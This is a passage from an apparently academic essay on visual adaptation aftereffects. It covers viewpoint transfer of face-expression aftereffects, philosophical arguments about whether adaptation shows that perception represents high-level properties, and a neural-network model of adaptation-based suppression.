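| Identity | The exact shapes of the features and the colouring of the skin | The typical arrangement of an expression, such as raised mouth corners |
| Viewpoint | Widths, slopes, sideways positions and the parts of the face in view | The heights of features, the colouring and the general direction of many slopes |

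Moving the adapter is the most direct control for adaptation in small patches, but it can still affect cells that respond to the same pattern over a wide area. Changing the adapter's size also shifts its features, but less thoroughly. If a smile doubles in size, its corners still slope up at the same angle, and features near the centre of the image hardly move.

Changing the person is a weak control for expression in particular. Most people's mouths are in about the same place and turn up when they smile, so much of the tilt aftereffect field remains when the person changes. The reduced aftereffects that Song and colleagues found between different people could therefore be partly local.

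Changing the viewpoint alters the image much more, because parts of the face at different depths move by different amounts. If x is the distance of a point to the right of the centre of the head, y its height and z its distance toward the observer, turning the head by an angle θ moves the point in the picture from (x, y) to

(x cos θ + z sin θ, y)

This ignores perspective. The tip of the nose has a large z, so it moves far to one side, while one ear disappears behind the head.

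But the turn doesn't change y, so the eyes, mouth and chin stay at their original heights. This limits what the viewpoint test can show. Suppose half of a smiling mouth lies flat on the front of the face and slopes up at 15 degrees. A 45-degree turn shrinks its width to 71% of the original and leaves its rise unchanged, so it now slopes up at about 21 degrees. (On a real mouth, which curves around the teeth, the two halves would change by different amounts.) The corners still turn up, so some adaptation to upward slopes could carry over from one view to the other. A stronger test changes position or size as well as viewpoint.

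### The transfer ratio

The size of an aftereffect varies greatly with the faces, the exposure time and the observer, so a shift measured across viewpoints means little on its own. The transfer ratio accounts for this by dividing that shift by the shift at a single viewpoint. A ratio of 1 means that the change made no difference, and a ratio of 0 means that the aftereffect disappeared. The upside-down sad face in the experiment by Xu and colleagues would give a negative ratio, because it moved judgements in the opposite direction from the same face upright.

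The averages from Dickinson and Badcock give a ratio of 2.42/5.55, or 0.44, for a change between coarse and fine detail. (Like Song and colleagues, they measured the distance between the boundaries after opposite adapters, but this doesn't affect the ratio.) Song and colleagues' figures gave lower ratios, 0.22 and 0.26, for a change of person with the same configuration. Dickinson and Badcock argue that their aftereffect came entirely from early vision. If they are right, an aftereffect with no high-level component can survive a substantial change in the image, so a ratio well above zero does not by itself show that something high-level has adapted.

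A low ratio can be misleading too. Let L be the part of the matched shift that comes from local features and H the part that comes from the high-level property. If a change of viewpoint removes all of L and none of H, then

transfer ratio = H / (L + H)

If L is six steps and H is two, the ratio is 0.25, although the high-level part has transferred completely. Adapters that share fewer local features with the test in the matched condition would produce a smaller L and so a higher ratio, even if the brain treated viewpoint the same way. This makes ratios difficult to compare between laboratories.

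The ratio is also unreliable when the matched aftereffect is small. If the matched shift is two steps and the shift across views is one, the ratio is 0.5, but a one-step error in measuring the shift across views could make it 0 or 1.

### Changing the viewpoint

Researchers have tried the viewpoint test on face shape, expression and identity, and the aftereffect usually shrinks but does not disappear. Many experiments use a three-quarter view, in which the head is turned roughly halfway from front to profile.

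The largest reported loss is for face shape. In *View-Specific Coding of Face Shape*, Jeffery, Rhodes and Busey (2006) adapted people to faces with contracted or expanded features, all seen in three-quarter view from the left. This makes a similar distortion look normal, which psychologists call a figural aftereffect. The researchers then tested faces in the adapted view, from the front, and in the mirror-image three-quarter view from the right. The aftereffect was strong in the adapted view and substantially smaller in the other two. They took this as evidence that the mechanisms for face shape are view-specific.

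Benton, Etchells and colleagues (2007), in *Turning the other cheek*, measured expression aftereffects across five viewpoints, from three-quarter left to three-quarter right. They wanted to know whether people recognise expressions with flat templates, each for one view, or with a three-dimensional representation that applies to all views. The aftereffect weakened as the difference in view between the adapter and the test face increased, but it was still substantial between the two three-quarter views, which are roughly 90 degrees apart. Benton and colleagues note that earlier experiments had also found substantial identity aftereffects across 90 degrees.

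This result is probably the most relevant to testing whether a visual system represents emotion. A face in three-quarter view from the left has few edges in the same places as one from the right, so adaptation in small patches of the image should contribute much less than when the views match. But the brows and mouth are at the same heights in both views, and the corners of a smile turn up in both, so the result doesn't rule out some local contribution.

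*Probing the Visual Representation of Faces With Adaptation* (Jiang, Blanz and O'Toole, 2006) examines one of the cues that stay the same when the head turns. A person with pale skin and dark brows has them from every angle, so adaptation to colouring could transfer between views and look like adaptation to identity. The researchers first showed that identity aftereffects transfer across a substantial change of viewpoint. They then made morphs that varied only in shape or only in reflectance, which is how the skin reflects light. Adapting to either type of morph changed how the "opposite" face looked, both from the same viewpoint and from a different one.

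The shape morphs worked across views, so colouring can't explain all of the transfer. But these morphs would still have shared the heights of their features, such as a low mouth or a long chin. Jiang, Blanz and O'Toole suggest that high-level mechanisms combine local patterns of shape and reflectance into configurations that describe a face over a range of viewpoints. They also found that the processes behind the transfer are unlikely to be specific to faces. This makes it more plausible that the viewpoint test would work for objects, but it doesn't show that people adapt to categories such as dogs or chairs.

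### Familiar faces

*The role of familiarity in three-dimensional view-transferability of face identity adaptation* (2007), by the same three researchers, found that people who were more familiar with a face had a stronger identity aftereffect for it, and that the aftereffect transferred better to a new viewpoint. The second finding is more useful because familiarity changes the observer but not the pictures. Two views share the same local features whether or not the observer knows the face, so if those features produced all the transfer, it is hard to see why familiarity would increase it. A natural explanation is that people learn to connect different views of a face as they get to know it, and that this learning affects which mechanisms adapt.

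Other work fits this pattern. *Aftereffects in face processing* (2014), a research collection, describes weaker transfer across view and size for unfamiliar faces, and more robust transfer across views for familiar ones. *Face Adaptation and Face Priming as Tools for Getting Insights*, a review, covers transfer between different pictures of a familiar person. Most of the experiments used distortions, such as a greater distance between the eyes and the mouth, and found that aftereffects transferred with at most a small loss.

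Familiar faces introduce a different problem. Hills, Elward and Lewis (2008), in *Identity adaptation is mediated and moderated by visualisation ability*, found identity aftereffects when the adapter was a different view of the person, and also when it was only the person's name. People who scored higher on a visualisation test adapted more strongly to names. Knowing the person's nationality had no such effect. Hills and colleagues suggest that people imagine the face when they see the name, and that this causes the adaptation.

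The same thing could happen in a viewpoint experiment. Someone who sees a friend in profile might recognise them and picture them from the front, and the imagined view could then adapt mechanisms that respond only to front views. The aftereffect would transfer even though the two views shared no adapted mechanism. This explanation is less convincing for expression, since words for emotions produced no significant aftereffect in Fox and Barton's experiment. It is also less convincing for strangers, whom observers have never seen from another angle. Unfamiliar faces are therefore a cleaner test, even though they usually produce less transfer.

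### Viewpoint can adapt too

The viewpoint test varies the angle of the face while measuring adaptation to another property. But people also adapt to the angle itself. In *Viewer-Centered Object Representation in the Human Visual System Revealed by Viewpoint Aftereffects*, Fang and He (2005) showed observers a face turned 30 degrees to one side for five seconds, then a blank screen for two seconds, then a nearly frontal test face for a fifth of a second. Observers said whether the test face pointed left or right.

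Without an adapter, viewers could easily detect that a face was turned by three degrees. After the adapter, a face pointing straight ahead often appeared to point away from the adapter's direction, and so did some faces turned slightly toward it. Fang and He found the same effect with cars and abstract wire objects. They kept the adapter drifting around the screen and put each test image in a random place, so adaptation in fixed patches of the retina is an unlikely cause.

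The viewpoint test changed the local features and kept the high-level property. Two controls did the reverse, keeping the local features almost the same while changing what people saw.

For the first of these, they used the wire objects. The picture of such an object turned by 30 degrees is almost the same as its picture at 150 degrees, except at the few points where one wire passes in front of another. Those points determine whether the object appears to point toward the observer or away. The 30-degree adapter had a much stronger effect on test objects that pointed toward the observer, and the 150-degree adapter on those that pointed away. Adaptation to the lines in the picture would have affected both sets of test objects about equally.

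The other control used a face that was visible only in patches. Special glasses made the same patches appear either behind a textured screen or in front of it. Observers saw one continuous face through the gaps when the patches seemed to be behind the screen, and separate fragments when they seemed to be in front. Eight observers showed a clear viewpoint aftereffect when they saw a whole face and none when they saw fragments. This is strong evidence that at least one face aftereffect depends on more than local features. A viewpoint test of expression can't provide quite the same kind of evidence, because some local features always remain when the face turns.

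The viewpoint aftereffect also affects how to interpret a reduced expression aftereffect. If some high-level mechanisms respond to faces only from particular angles, the part of an expression aftereffect that disappears when the head turns may come from those mechanisms, such as ones that respond to an angry face seen from the left. L, as defined earlier, would then include high-level adaptation as well as adaptation to lines and shading.

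An adapter turned to the left can also make a frontal test face appear to turn slightly to the right, so the observer judges the expression of a face that seems to be at a different angle. The experimenter can control for this by comparing a happy adapter with an angry one at the same viewpoint. Both should make the test face appear to turn by about the same amount, so the difference between the boundaries measured after each adapter should reflect expression.

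### Interpreting full, partial and failed transfer

Full transfer means that the aftereffect is as strong across views as within one view. The simplest interpretation is that the adapted mechanisms respond to the property in the same way from both angles. Before accepting this, one has to check that the change of view was large enough to disrupt the local features. A turn of five degrees would leave almost every edge near its original place, so full transfer across it would be very weak evidence for this interpretation.

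Partial transfer is the usual result, and it has at least three possible explanations. The visual system might contain some mechanisms that respond to an angry face from any angle and others that respond only to a particular angle. Alternatively, every mechanism might respond best to one angle and fairly well to neighbouring ones, which is called broad view tuning. Or the transfer might come from local cues that change little when the face turns, such as the height of the brows.

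A simple model shows how to separate a mixture from broad tuning. Suppose that each view-tuned unit has a preferred angle, that its response falls off around that angle as a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the adapter weakens the unit in proportion to its response. If the preferred angles cover the whole range evenly and every unit is tuned in this way, the transfer ratio at a difference of θ degrees is approximately

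e^(−θ²/4σ²)

If a share g of the matched aftereffect comes from units that respond equally to all views, the ratio is instead

g + (1 − g) e^(−θ²/4σ²)

The table uses invented settings to compare broad tuning alone (σ = 40°) with a mixture in which 30% of the matched aftereffect is independent of view and the rest comes from narrowly tuned units (σ = 15°).

| Difference in view | Ratio with broad tuning only | Ratio with a mixture |
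|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 45° | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| 90° | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 135° | 0.06 | 0.30 |

An experiment that only compared 0 and 90 degrees couldn't distinguish these two systems. At 135 degrees, for example from a three-quarter view on one side to a profile on the other, the aftereffect should have nearly disappeared under broad tuning but levelled off under the mixture. Benton and colleagues found a gradual decline, which is compatible with either system because their views were at most about 90 degrees apart.

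In *View-contingent aftereffects suggest joint coding of face shape and view*, Welling, Jones and colleagues moved the mouth in opposite directions in front and three-quarter views. Observers developed opposite aftereffects for the two views, as they had for human and monkey faces. At least some of the mechanisms must therefore respond to a combination of shape and view, which is consistent with both broad tuning and a mixture.

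To measure how much of the transfer comes from surviving local cues, an experimenter can change size and position along with viewpoint, or let the adapter drift as Fang and He did. These changes should weaken a tilt aftereffect field considerably more than they weaken adaptation in mechanisms that respond to expression over a wide area. The effect of familiarity on transfer suggests that local cues don't fully explain the transfer for identity, but there is no equally clear result for expression.

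A failure to transfer is even harder to interpret. It shows only that the experiment did not detect adaptation in anything the two conditions share, and the visual system may still represent the property. When Xu and colleagues moved a sad face just below the test faces, the aftereffect disappeared, even though people can recognise sadness in more than one part of the screen. The visual system could have separate mechanisms for sad faces in different places, or from different angles, and combine their responses at a later stage that adapts too little for the experiment to detect.

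Fang and He's own results include a similar case. Adapting to a face turned by 60 degrees had very little effect on the apparent direction of a frontal face, much less than adapting to one turned by 30 degrees. Observers can see that a face is turned by 60 degrees, but the aftereffect is probably weak because the mechanisms for such a large turn contribute little when people judge whether a nearly frontal face points left or right.

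The result can even depend on which image comes first. Hills and Lewis (2012), in *FIAEs in Famous Faces are Mediated by Type of Processing*, tested identity aftereffects between upright and upside-down faces. With famous people, the aftereffect transferred from an upside-down adapter to an upright test face but not from an upright adapter to an upside-down test face. The successful transfer suggests that upright and upside-down faces share some mechanism for identity, which an experiment with only upright adapters might have missed. It is therefore worth running a viewpoint test in both directions before drawing conclusions from a failure to transfer.

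## What an aftereffect shows about what is represented

An expression aftereffect that survives a large change of viewpoint is hard to explain by local features alone. But concluding from it that the visual system represents anger takes several more steps, and philosophers have disputed most of them. They want to know whether someone looking at an angry face literally sees the anger, or sees only shapes and colours and then infers the anger in thought.

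### The argument

The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. After exposure to things that have a property, such as angry faces, people judge later things to have less of it.
2. This shift is a change in perception, not in judgement.
3. No low-level property explains the shift.
4. So perception represents the high-level property.

The premises support the conclusion as the best available explanation, though they don't guarantee it. William Fish defended a version of this argument in 2013. Everyone agrees that people see size, orientation, colour and motion, all of which produce aftereffects, so he inferred that people also see other properties that produce them. Ned Block published a more detailed version in 2014. *Semantic satiation and perceiving meanings* (Başoğlu, 2026) describes the experiment Block relied on. Butler and colleagues had people look at a fearful face for a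 minute, and an ambiguous morph of fear and anger then looked angrier to them.

Few people dispute the first premise for faces. Smortchkova (2020), in *After-effects and the reach of perceptual content*, lists reported aftereffects for age, gender, gaze direction, attractiveness and cuteness, and similar ones for voices. But the premise is less informative than it seems, because an anti-expression can shift judgements of fear without itself expressing an emotion.

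### Perception or thought

Block argues that adaptation distinguishes perception from thought. Part of his evidence is a 2012 brain-imaging experiment by Schwiedrzik and colleagues, who compared adaptation with hysteresis, the tendency to see an ambiguous stimulus as more like the one before it. Adaptation to tilt involved early visual areas but not the frontal and parietal areas associated with thought.

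A finding about imagined faces supports the same distinction. Smortchkova describes an experiment by D'Ascenzo, Tommasi and Laeng in which an androgynous face looked more male after people had seen a female face, but more female after they had only imagined one. If the ordinary aftereffect came from having women in mind, imagining a woman should have shifted judgements in the same direction as seeing one. The contrast may not hold for every property, because other researchers have reported ordinary identity aftereffects from imagined faces, and Hills and colleagues found them after showing people only a name.

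In *Reply to Block*, Burge (2014) objects that the brain-imaging experiment concerned tilt, which everyone agrees is perceptual. He also thinks that a simple division between perception and thought leaves out a level of cognition between perception and the kind of thought that can be stated in sentences. One example is an animal's mental map of its surroundings, which is not tied to any one sense. Block had written that adaptation could hardly be cognitive because it doesn't depend on what the person judges. Burge calls this a slip, since a mental map can also change without the animal judging anything.

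Helton (2016), in *Recent issues in high-level perception*, argues that thoughts can adapt. In her example, you read a long list of very large mansions and then a list of medium-sized houses. You immediately think "what small houses!", without effort or conscious inference. You have seen only words and numbers, so reading the first list can't have adapted your perception of size. Helton thinks we could construct similar cases for almost any property that comes in degrees.

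Block answers that some high-level aftereffects occur even when people aren't aware of the adapter. He finds it implausible that an unconscious thought could shift a conscious one in this way. Helton replies that unconscious thoughts do seem to influence conscious ones. In one experiment, people choosing a manager for a construction company preferred male candidates but gave reasons that had nothing to do with gender. This is a fair reply to the general claim, but a lasting bias in favour of men is not much like a temporary shift away from what one has just seen. Block's evidence is also mixed, since Smortchkova cites an experiment in which identity aftereffects disappeared when the adapter was made invisible.

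Smortchkova thinks Helton's example differs from a real aftereffect, which does not go away when people know about it. People might picture the mansions while reading, so she replaces them with a list of Britain's most expensive streets, after which a house at the average price seems cheap. She compares this with anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen influences their next estimate. People can reduce anchoring by deliberately considering reasons against the first number, or even by reading a warning about the effect. Nobody has tested these strategies on her house-price example, but they would plausibly work.

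Perceptual aftereffects nearly always push judgements away from the adapter, whereas anchoring can pull them toward the first number. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. People who had first seen a wheel stop at 10 gave estimates around 25%, and those who had seen it stop at 65 gave estimates around 45%.

Smortchkova therefore suggests adding to the argument the condition that people can't correct the shift by thinking about it. This excludes the house prices, but it may not exclude every thought. Helton points out that superstitions and intuitive but wrong answers to mathematical puzzles can persist against a person's better judgement. The best evidence that face aftereffects are perceptual is probably the combination of their resistance to correction, their time course and their direction, since none of these is enough by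 itself.

### Shapes that always accompany an expression

Block's first argument against a low-level explanation is that a single property, anger, would explain the aftereffects more simply. Anger can show in the brows, the eyes or the mouth, in faces of different shapes. In a passage that Burge quotes, Block says explaining the aftereffects by geometry alone would take "increasingly baroque congeries of low-level properties".

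Block's other argument uses an experiment by Susilo and colleagues, who altered the proportions of faces and made letter Ts of corresponding heights. When the faces and Ts were upside down, adaptation transferred between them about as well as it did from one face to another. When they were upright, only about 45% of the aftereffect was common to faces and Ts (a transfer ratio of 0.45), and the rest was specific to faces. Block concluded that the aftereffect for upright faces was due more to the visual system representing the face as a face than to the shapes it shared with a T.

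Burge replies that an upright face has many shapes that a T lacks. Adaptation to those shapes could produce the face-specific 55% without any contribution from a representation of faces as such. The result rules out simple proportions as the explanation, but not a more complex pattern that the visual system detects only in upright faces.

Results from rearranging the parts of a face are similarly hard to interpret. Butler and colleagues also made adapters whose quarters came alternately from faces with two different expressions, and these produced no aftereffect, which suggests that the whole face matters. But mixing the quarters would also have broken up any complex pattern of shapes typical of one expression, and the local aftereffects of the two sets of quarters might have cancelled each other out.

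Burge's general objection concerns what he calls generic shapes. The visual system can learn to treat many specific shapes alike. For example, bananas differ in length and curvature, but a person may respond to all their outlines in the same way and so recognise them as edible. Similarly, one generic shape may cover all the arrangements of brows, eyes and mouth that lead a person to call a face angry. That shape would then be present whenever the person sees anger in a face.

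If only the mechanism for the generic shape adapts, and people apply the concept of anger at a later stage, then the shift in the boundary is an inherited aftereffect, and nothing that represents anger has adapted. Burge concludes that adaptation by itself can't show, even provisionally, that a high-level representation belongs to perception.

A defender of Block could answer that the shapes in this group have little in common except that they are ways of looking angry. Burge largely accepts this. He thinks the grouping would be inexplicable without the faces and emotions that caused people to form it. But that explains why the visual system groups those shapes together without showing whether anger is represented in the visual system or in a later stage that uses its output. The appeal to simplicity is therefore weaker than it first seems, because the visual system could detect the shapes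 without the concept of anger even if a person needs that concept to describe the group.

This matters especially when asking whether vision represents kinds of object. Burge expects that people who know a lot about pianos, unlike other people, would adapt to the shapes that distinguish one type of piano from another, but he sees no evidence that the visual system represents pianos as pianos. So training could produce a new aftereffect by teaching people to group shapes differently.

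Burge nevertheless thinks Block is probably right about faces and some expressions. He would combine adaptation with other evidence, such as the brain areas involved, how people acquire the representation, and whether their responses depend on where the image falls on the retina.

Smortchkova argues against low-level explanations because aftereffects can transfer between stimuli that share no shapes. For example, faces looked sadder after people had heard laughter, and aftereffects of age transferred from hands to faces. But someone who hears laughter may imagine a smiling face and adapt to that. Experiments on people who can't form mental images could test this. The evidence is also inconsistent, since Fox and Barton found no significant expression aftereffect from sounds.

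### A moving category boundary

Smortchkova thinks that high-level aftereffects aren't cognitive, because people can't reason them away, but that they also differ from low-level ones. They transfer between categories such as bodies and faces, and they more often depend on awareness of the adapter. She also says that they need less exposure than low-level aftereffects, but this is doubtful, since Dickinson and Badcock measured a tilt-like aftereffect after 0.16 seconds of exposure.

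She considers these aftereffects perceptual but doesn't think they are a good guide to what perception represents. Exposure might change how angry a face has to look before people call it angry, rather than how the face looks.

For tilt, experimenters can separate a change in perception from a change in what the observer counts as "vertical". They adapt one part of the visual field, then ask the observer to adjust a line there until it matches a line in an unadapted part. A change in what counts as "vertical" affects both lines equally, so it can't produce a mismatch. Storrs points out in *Are high-level aftereffects perceptual?* that this test isn't available for high-level aftereffects, which seem to spread across the whole visual field. But it may be possible for facial expression, because Xu and colleagues found that an expression aftereffect disappeared when they moved the adapter just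 below the test face. If a larger experiment confirmed this, observers could match a face in an adapted location to one in an unadapted location.

Some evidence suggests that categories do affect aftereffects. Bestelmeyer and colleagues found opposite aftereffects for male and female faces, but not for female and exaggeratedly female faces, even though the difference in shape was the same for both pairs. Smortchkova takes this as a sign that exposure changes how people assign faces to categories.

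She suggests that such a change could happen automatically within the visual system. People who learn Russian words for two shades of blue may come to see a new boundary between the shades, without deciding to each time. A boundary between angry and neutral faces might likewise become part of vision and then move with exposure. The resulting aftereffect would resist correction and not involve conscious judgement. But the visual system would need only low-level shapes and a movable boundary to produce it, so the experimenter couldn't infer that the system represented anger.

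This may not avoid the conclusion. If a process within vision sorts faces into angry and neutral, its output looks very much like a representation of anger. Smortchkova would answer that the sorting might use only shapes, and that a defender of the argument has to show otherwise. The result for male and female faces doesn't show who is right, because we would also expect it if the visual system represented gender.

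In her more recent paper, *Can Empirical Effects Extend the Reach of Perceptual Content?*, Smortchkova extends these doubts to perceptual learning, in which training changes what people perceive. She questions whether such effects are perceptual and whether they can identify which high-level property people perceive.

### What a pine tree looks like

Argumenta (2026) published a collection on perceiving high-level properties. In the same issue, Voltolini (2026), in *The Necessary and Jointly Sufficient Conditions for a Higher-level Property*, proposes a general criterion for which of these properties people can perceive: they must grasp the property immediately, and by grouping parts of what they see into a whole. He treats adaptation as one sign of immediacy, along with speed and automaticity. On this view, an aftereffect counts in favour of perception but can't establish it without evidence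 of grouping.

Voltolini thinks that faces and gender meet both conditions but that natural kinds do not. He imagines a person on another planet who learns to recognise conifers that look exactly like pines but belong to a different species. When she returns to Earth, real pines look the same to her as those trees did. He concludes that she perceives a pine-like appearance common to both, not the property of being a pine.

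If he is right, an adaptation experiment could never show that people see something as a pine, because the lookalikes would produce the same aftereffect. But the argument assumes that two experiences that feel the same must represent the same property. Someone who thinks that representation depends partly on which trees a person learned from could reject that assumption. The example is also less persuasive for artificial kinds. Helton suggests that being a chair may be mainly a matter of function, such as being usable for sitting, rather than of a hidden nature that a lookalike could lack.

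### Number

Fish's main example was number. In 2008, Burr and Ross reported an aftereffect of number, in which a group of dots appears less numerous after people look at a group with more dots. They argued that people have a visual sense of number.

Durgin objected in the same year that people might have adapted to density, meaning how closely the dots are packed. Robert Briscoe later used this objection against Fish. The two properties are easy to confuse, because doubling the dots in a fixed area also doubles their density. Changing the area separates them, as in this invented example:

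| | Dots | Area | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 200 | 100 cm² | 2 per cm² |
| Test display | 100 | 50 cm² | 2 per cm² |

The test display has half as many dots as the adapter but the same density. If people adapt to number, the test display should look less numerous than it did before adaptation. If they adapt only to density, the test display's apparent density should barely change, so their judgement of its number should barely change either.

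Smortchkova reports a different reply from Sam Clarke. Experiments on other magnitudes have found transfer between the senses that simple sensory properties can't explain, and the same may be true of number. The density of dots, for example, can't explain an effect that carries over to a series of sounds.

But this reply supports one premise and weakens another. A representation that applies equally to dots and sounds may not be visual, and Clarke suggests that it might not even be perceptual. Burge, too, places some representations of magnitude at the level of cognition between perception and thought, because they are independent of any one sense. The same problem arises for aftereffects that transfer from laughter to faces. As the adapter and test have less in common as images, it becomes harder to explain the aftereffect by low-level properties but easier to explain it by something outside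 vision.

### Repeating a word until it seems meaningless

When someone repeats a word many times, it begins to seem strange and lose its meaning, which psychologists call semantic satiation. Some philosophers treat this as an aftereffect of meaning and conclude that people perceive the meanings of words much as they perceive colours.

Several experiments suggest that repetition affects how people process meaning. After seeing "fruit" repeatedly, people took longer to confirm that an apple was a fruit. Ströberg and colleagues measured a brain response that normally differs between related and unrelated words. The difference was smaller after 30 repetitions of a word than after 3, even though they varied the appearance of the letters.

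Başoğlu accepts that these effects may involve meaning, but argues that they don't show adaptation to meaning itself. When Tian and Huber repeated a category using different words, the slowing disappeared. This resembles a viewpoint test for words, with a transfer ratio close to zero. They concluded that repetition weakens the link between a word's form and its meaning but leaves both intact. In another experiment, the slowing disappeared when different speakers said the repeated word, although the change of voice may have drawn listeners' attention away from its meaning.

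People also mostly describe the experience in terms of the word's form. In a 1907 study, someone who had stared at "blood" for over a minute reported that the b and d looked like an upside-down p and q. More recently, Moulin and colleagues asked people to write "the" up to 60 times. Half said their handwriting looked strange, and 45% said the word seemed misspelt. Repeating a nonsense word can cause a similar feeling, even though the word has no meaning.

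Başoğlu's explanation fits these reports better than a loss of perceived meaning does. Slower answers and a weaker brain response can show that repetition affects the processing of meaning, but they don't show how the word appears to the person reading it.

### Information, representation and experience

Participants in this debate want to establish different things. A system carries information about a property if its states vary with the property reliably enough that one could infer the property from them. It represents the property if its states can be accurate or inaccurate about it. It consciously experiences the property if the property affects what its experience is like.

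Burge places the boundary between information and representation within vision. The light receptors in the eye respond differently to a smiling face and a frowning one, so their responses carry information about expression. But the receptors don't represent a face as happy, and they can't misrepresent its expression.

An aftereffect is strong evidence that some mechanism's responses carried information distinguishing the adapters. If judgements shift one way after happy faces and the other way after angry ones, some mechanism must have responded differently to the two sets of faces. This conclusion is modest, because it holds even if the aftereffect began in the light receptors and later stages inherited it.

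Evidence of representation is harder to obtain. For Burge, perceptual representation involves constancy, the ability to represent the same property despite large changes in the image, as when we see a plate as round from several angles. An aftereffect that transfers across viewpoints suggests that the adapted mechanism responds to something that stays the same while the image changes. That could be anger or a generic shape typical of anger. Transfer therefore makes representation more likely but does not settle exactly what the system represents.

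The aftereffect is much weaker evidence about conscious experience than about what the visual system represents. Burge holds that perception can be unconscious, and the fact that people adapt to stimuli they never noticed supports him. Başoğlu points out that someone could accept that the visual system represents anger and still deny that this changes what it is like to see the face.

Even philosophers who think that high-level properties enter experience disagree about whether an experience of them can be purely sensory, like an experience of colour. Sacchi (2025), in *Against the Conceptualist Argument against Sensory Liberalism*, distinguishes sensory liberals, who think it can, from cognitive liberals, who deny this. Adaptation could shift the boundary between happy and angry faces by the same amount whichever view is right.

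## Giving a neural network a state that adapts

Philosophers can argue about what a person's aftereffect shows because people have aftereffects. An ordinary image classifier has none. Each of its units computes

r = ReLU(b + Wx)

where x is the list of activations the unit receives, W is its weights, b is a constant called the bias, and ReLU is the step that turns a negative total into zero. W and b are fixed after training and x depends only on the current image, so nothing in this formula can record an earlier one.

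### The suppression rule

Vinken, Boix and Kreiman (2020), in *Incorporating intrinsic suppression in deep neural networks captures dynamics of adaptation*, gave each unit a record of its own recent activity. Their model was the fatigue of single neurons, which become harder to excite the more they fire. The rule has two parts:

s(t) = αs(t−1) + (1−α)r(t−1)

r(t) = ReLU(b + Wx(t) − βs(t))

The network processes one image at each time step t. r(t) is the unit's response, and s(t) is its adaptation state, a running average of its past responses. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the state changes. Vinken and colleagues used 0.96, so at each step the state keeps 96% of its old value and adds 4% of the latest response. The constant β sets how strongly the state suppresses the unit, and they used 0.7. Setting β to zero gives the ordinary network, and a negative β would make a unit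 respond more after activity.

They added this rule to AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier already trained on a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing its weights. They gave the same α and β to every unit except those in the decoder, the final layer, which classifies the object. They chose the two values so that suppression would build up and fade gradually, and did not fit them to brain recordings or human judgements.

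The table shows one unit over time, starting from an unadapted state. Its drive, b + Wx, is 1 while the adapter or the test image is present and 0 while the screen is blank.

| Time step | Drive | State s | Response r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (adapter appears) | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 100 (adapter ends) | 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 110 (last blank step) | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |
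| 111 (test image) | 1 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

The response settles when it equals the state, where r = 1 − 0.7r, so r = 1/1.7, or about 0.59. The unit is silent during the ten blank steps, so the state shrinks by 4% a step and is about 0.39 when the test image arrives. The drive that first produced a response of 1 now produces 1 − 0.7 × 0.39, or about 0.73.

Because the rule subtracts, it reduces weak responses by a larger proportion than strong ones. At a state of 0.39, it subtracts 0.27 from any drive, so a drive of 0.5 yields 0.23, less than half its usual response, and a drive of 0.2 yields no response.

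The unit adapts and recovers on a different time course from people. People's aftereffects grow by about the same amount with every doubling of exposure, whereas this unit is close to its limit after 50 steps. It also recovers quickly. Vinken and colleagues treated one time step as 50 milliseconds when they compared the network with recordings from a monkey, and on that scale the state falls to 37% of its value in about 1.2 seconds. Gao and colleagues estimated that the same decay takes 20 seconds for adaptation to the gender of faces, which would require an α of about 0.9975. Vinken and colleagues suggest combining several states with different speeds to cover a wider range of durations.

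### How suppression becomes specific to an image

In the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of a monkey's visual system, a neuron's response falls most when the same image appears again, even when a different image would have excited the neuron just as much beforehand. The suppression rule seems unable to produce this result, because a unit's state records only how much it responded, not what it responded to.

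A unit in a deep network also receives input from units that have adapted. Suppose two early units, U and V, both feed a later unit D with a weight of 1. Image A drives only U and image B drives only V, so before any adaptation D responds to each image with a strength of 1. The network then receives image A for 100 steps and a blank image for 10.

| Test image | Input to D | D's own suppression | D's response |
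|---|---|---|---|
| A (repeated) | 0.73, from the adapted U | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| B (new) | 1.00, from the rested V | 0.16 | 0.84 |

D's own suppression is the same for both images. The difference comes entirely from U. If B had been the adapter, D would have responded less to B.

Vinken and colleagues looked for this pattern in AlexNet with 1,000 pairs of photographs. In the first layer, how much each adapter suppressed a unit depended on how strongly the adapter had excited it. This relationship weakened in deeper layers. In the last two layers before the decoder, units that responded equally to both adapters were suppressed more, on average, by a repeated photograph than by the other one in the pair.

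The network's adaptation was less specific than the monkey's when the images were computer-generated faces. With responses scaled to a peak of 1, the network's fifth layer responded 0.07 more to a new face than to a repeated one, while the monkey's neurons responded 0.11 more. Photographs of varied objects produced a much larger difference in the network. Vinken and colleagues think the faces were too similar for the network, so adapting to one was almost like adapting to another. In most layers, the first image also suppressed the response to the second slightly more when the two images had similar activation patterns.

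Suppression also accumulates from layer to layer. In an experiment where rats saw one image on 90% of trials and another on 10%, the gap between responses to the rare and common images was wider in a later visual area than in the first. The gap also grew across the network's layers when several of them had suppression, but it stopped growing when only one did.

The example of U and D also shows inheritance on a small scale. An experimenter can switch off suppression in a network's early layers to measure how much of a late layer's weakening is inherited from them, but nobody can do this as cleanly in a person.

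### Stronger responses and shifted preferences

Some neurons respond more after adaptation, which is surprising if adaptation is a kind of fatigue. Vinken and colleagues found the same effect in their network and attribute it to disinhibition, in which one unit becomes more active because another unit that normally inhibits it has weakened.

Adaptation can increase a unit's response even when every unit follows a rule that can only suppress it. For example, a unit M that prefers male faces might receive excitation with a weight of 1 from an early unit for male features, and inhibition with a weight of −0.5 from an early unit for female features. An androgynous face drives both early units at 1, so M responds at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A female adapter drives only the unit for female features, so M does not respond and builds up no suppression. Afterwards, the unit for female features responds to the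 androgynous face at 0.73 instead of 1, and M responds at 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, more than a quarter above its original response.

In AlexNet, most units responded more weakly after exposure to any face. The exceptions were units with a strong preference for one gender, which responded more strongly after the network had adapted to the other. This enhancement appeared only in layers after the first one with suppression, as the explanation predicts.

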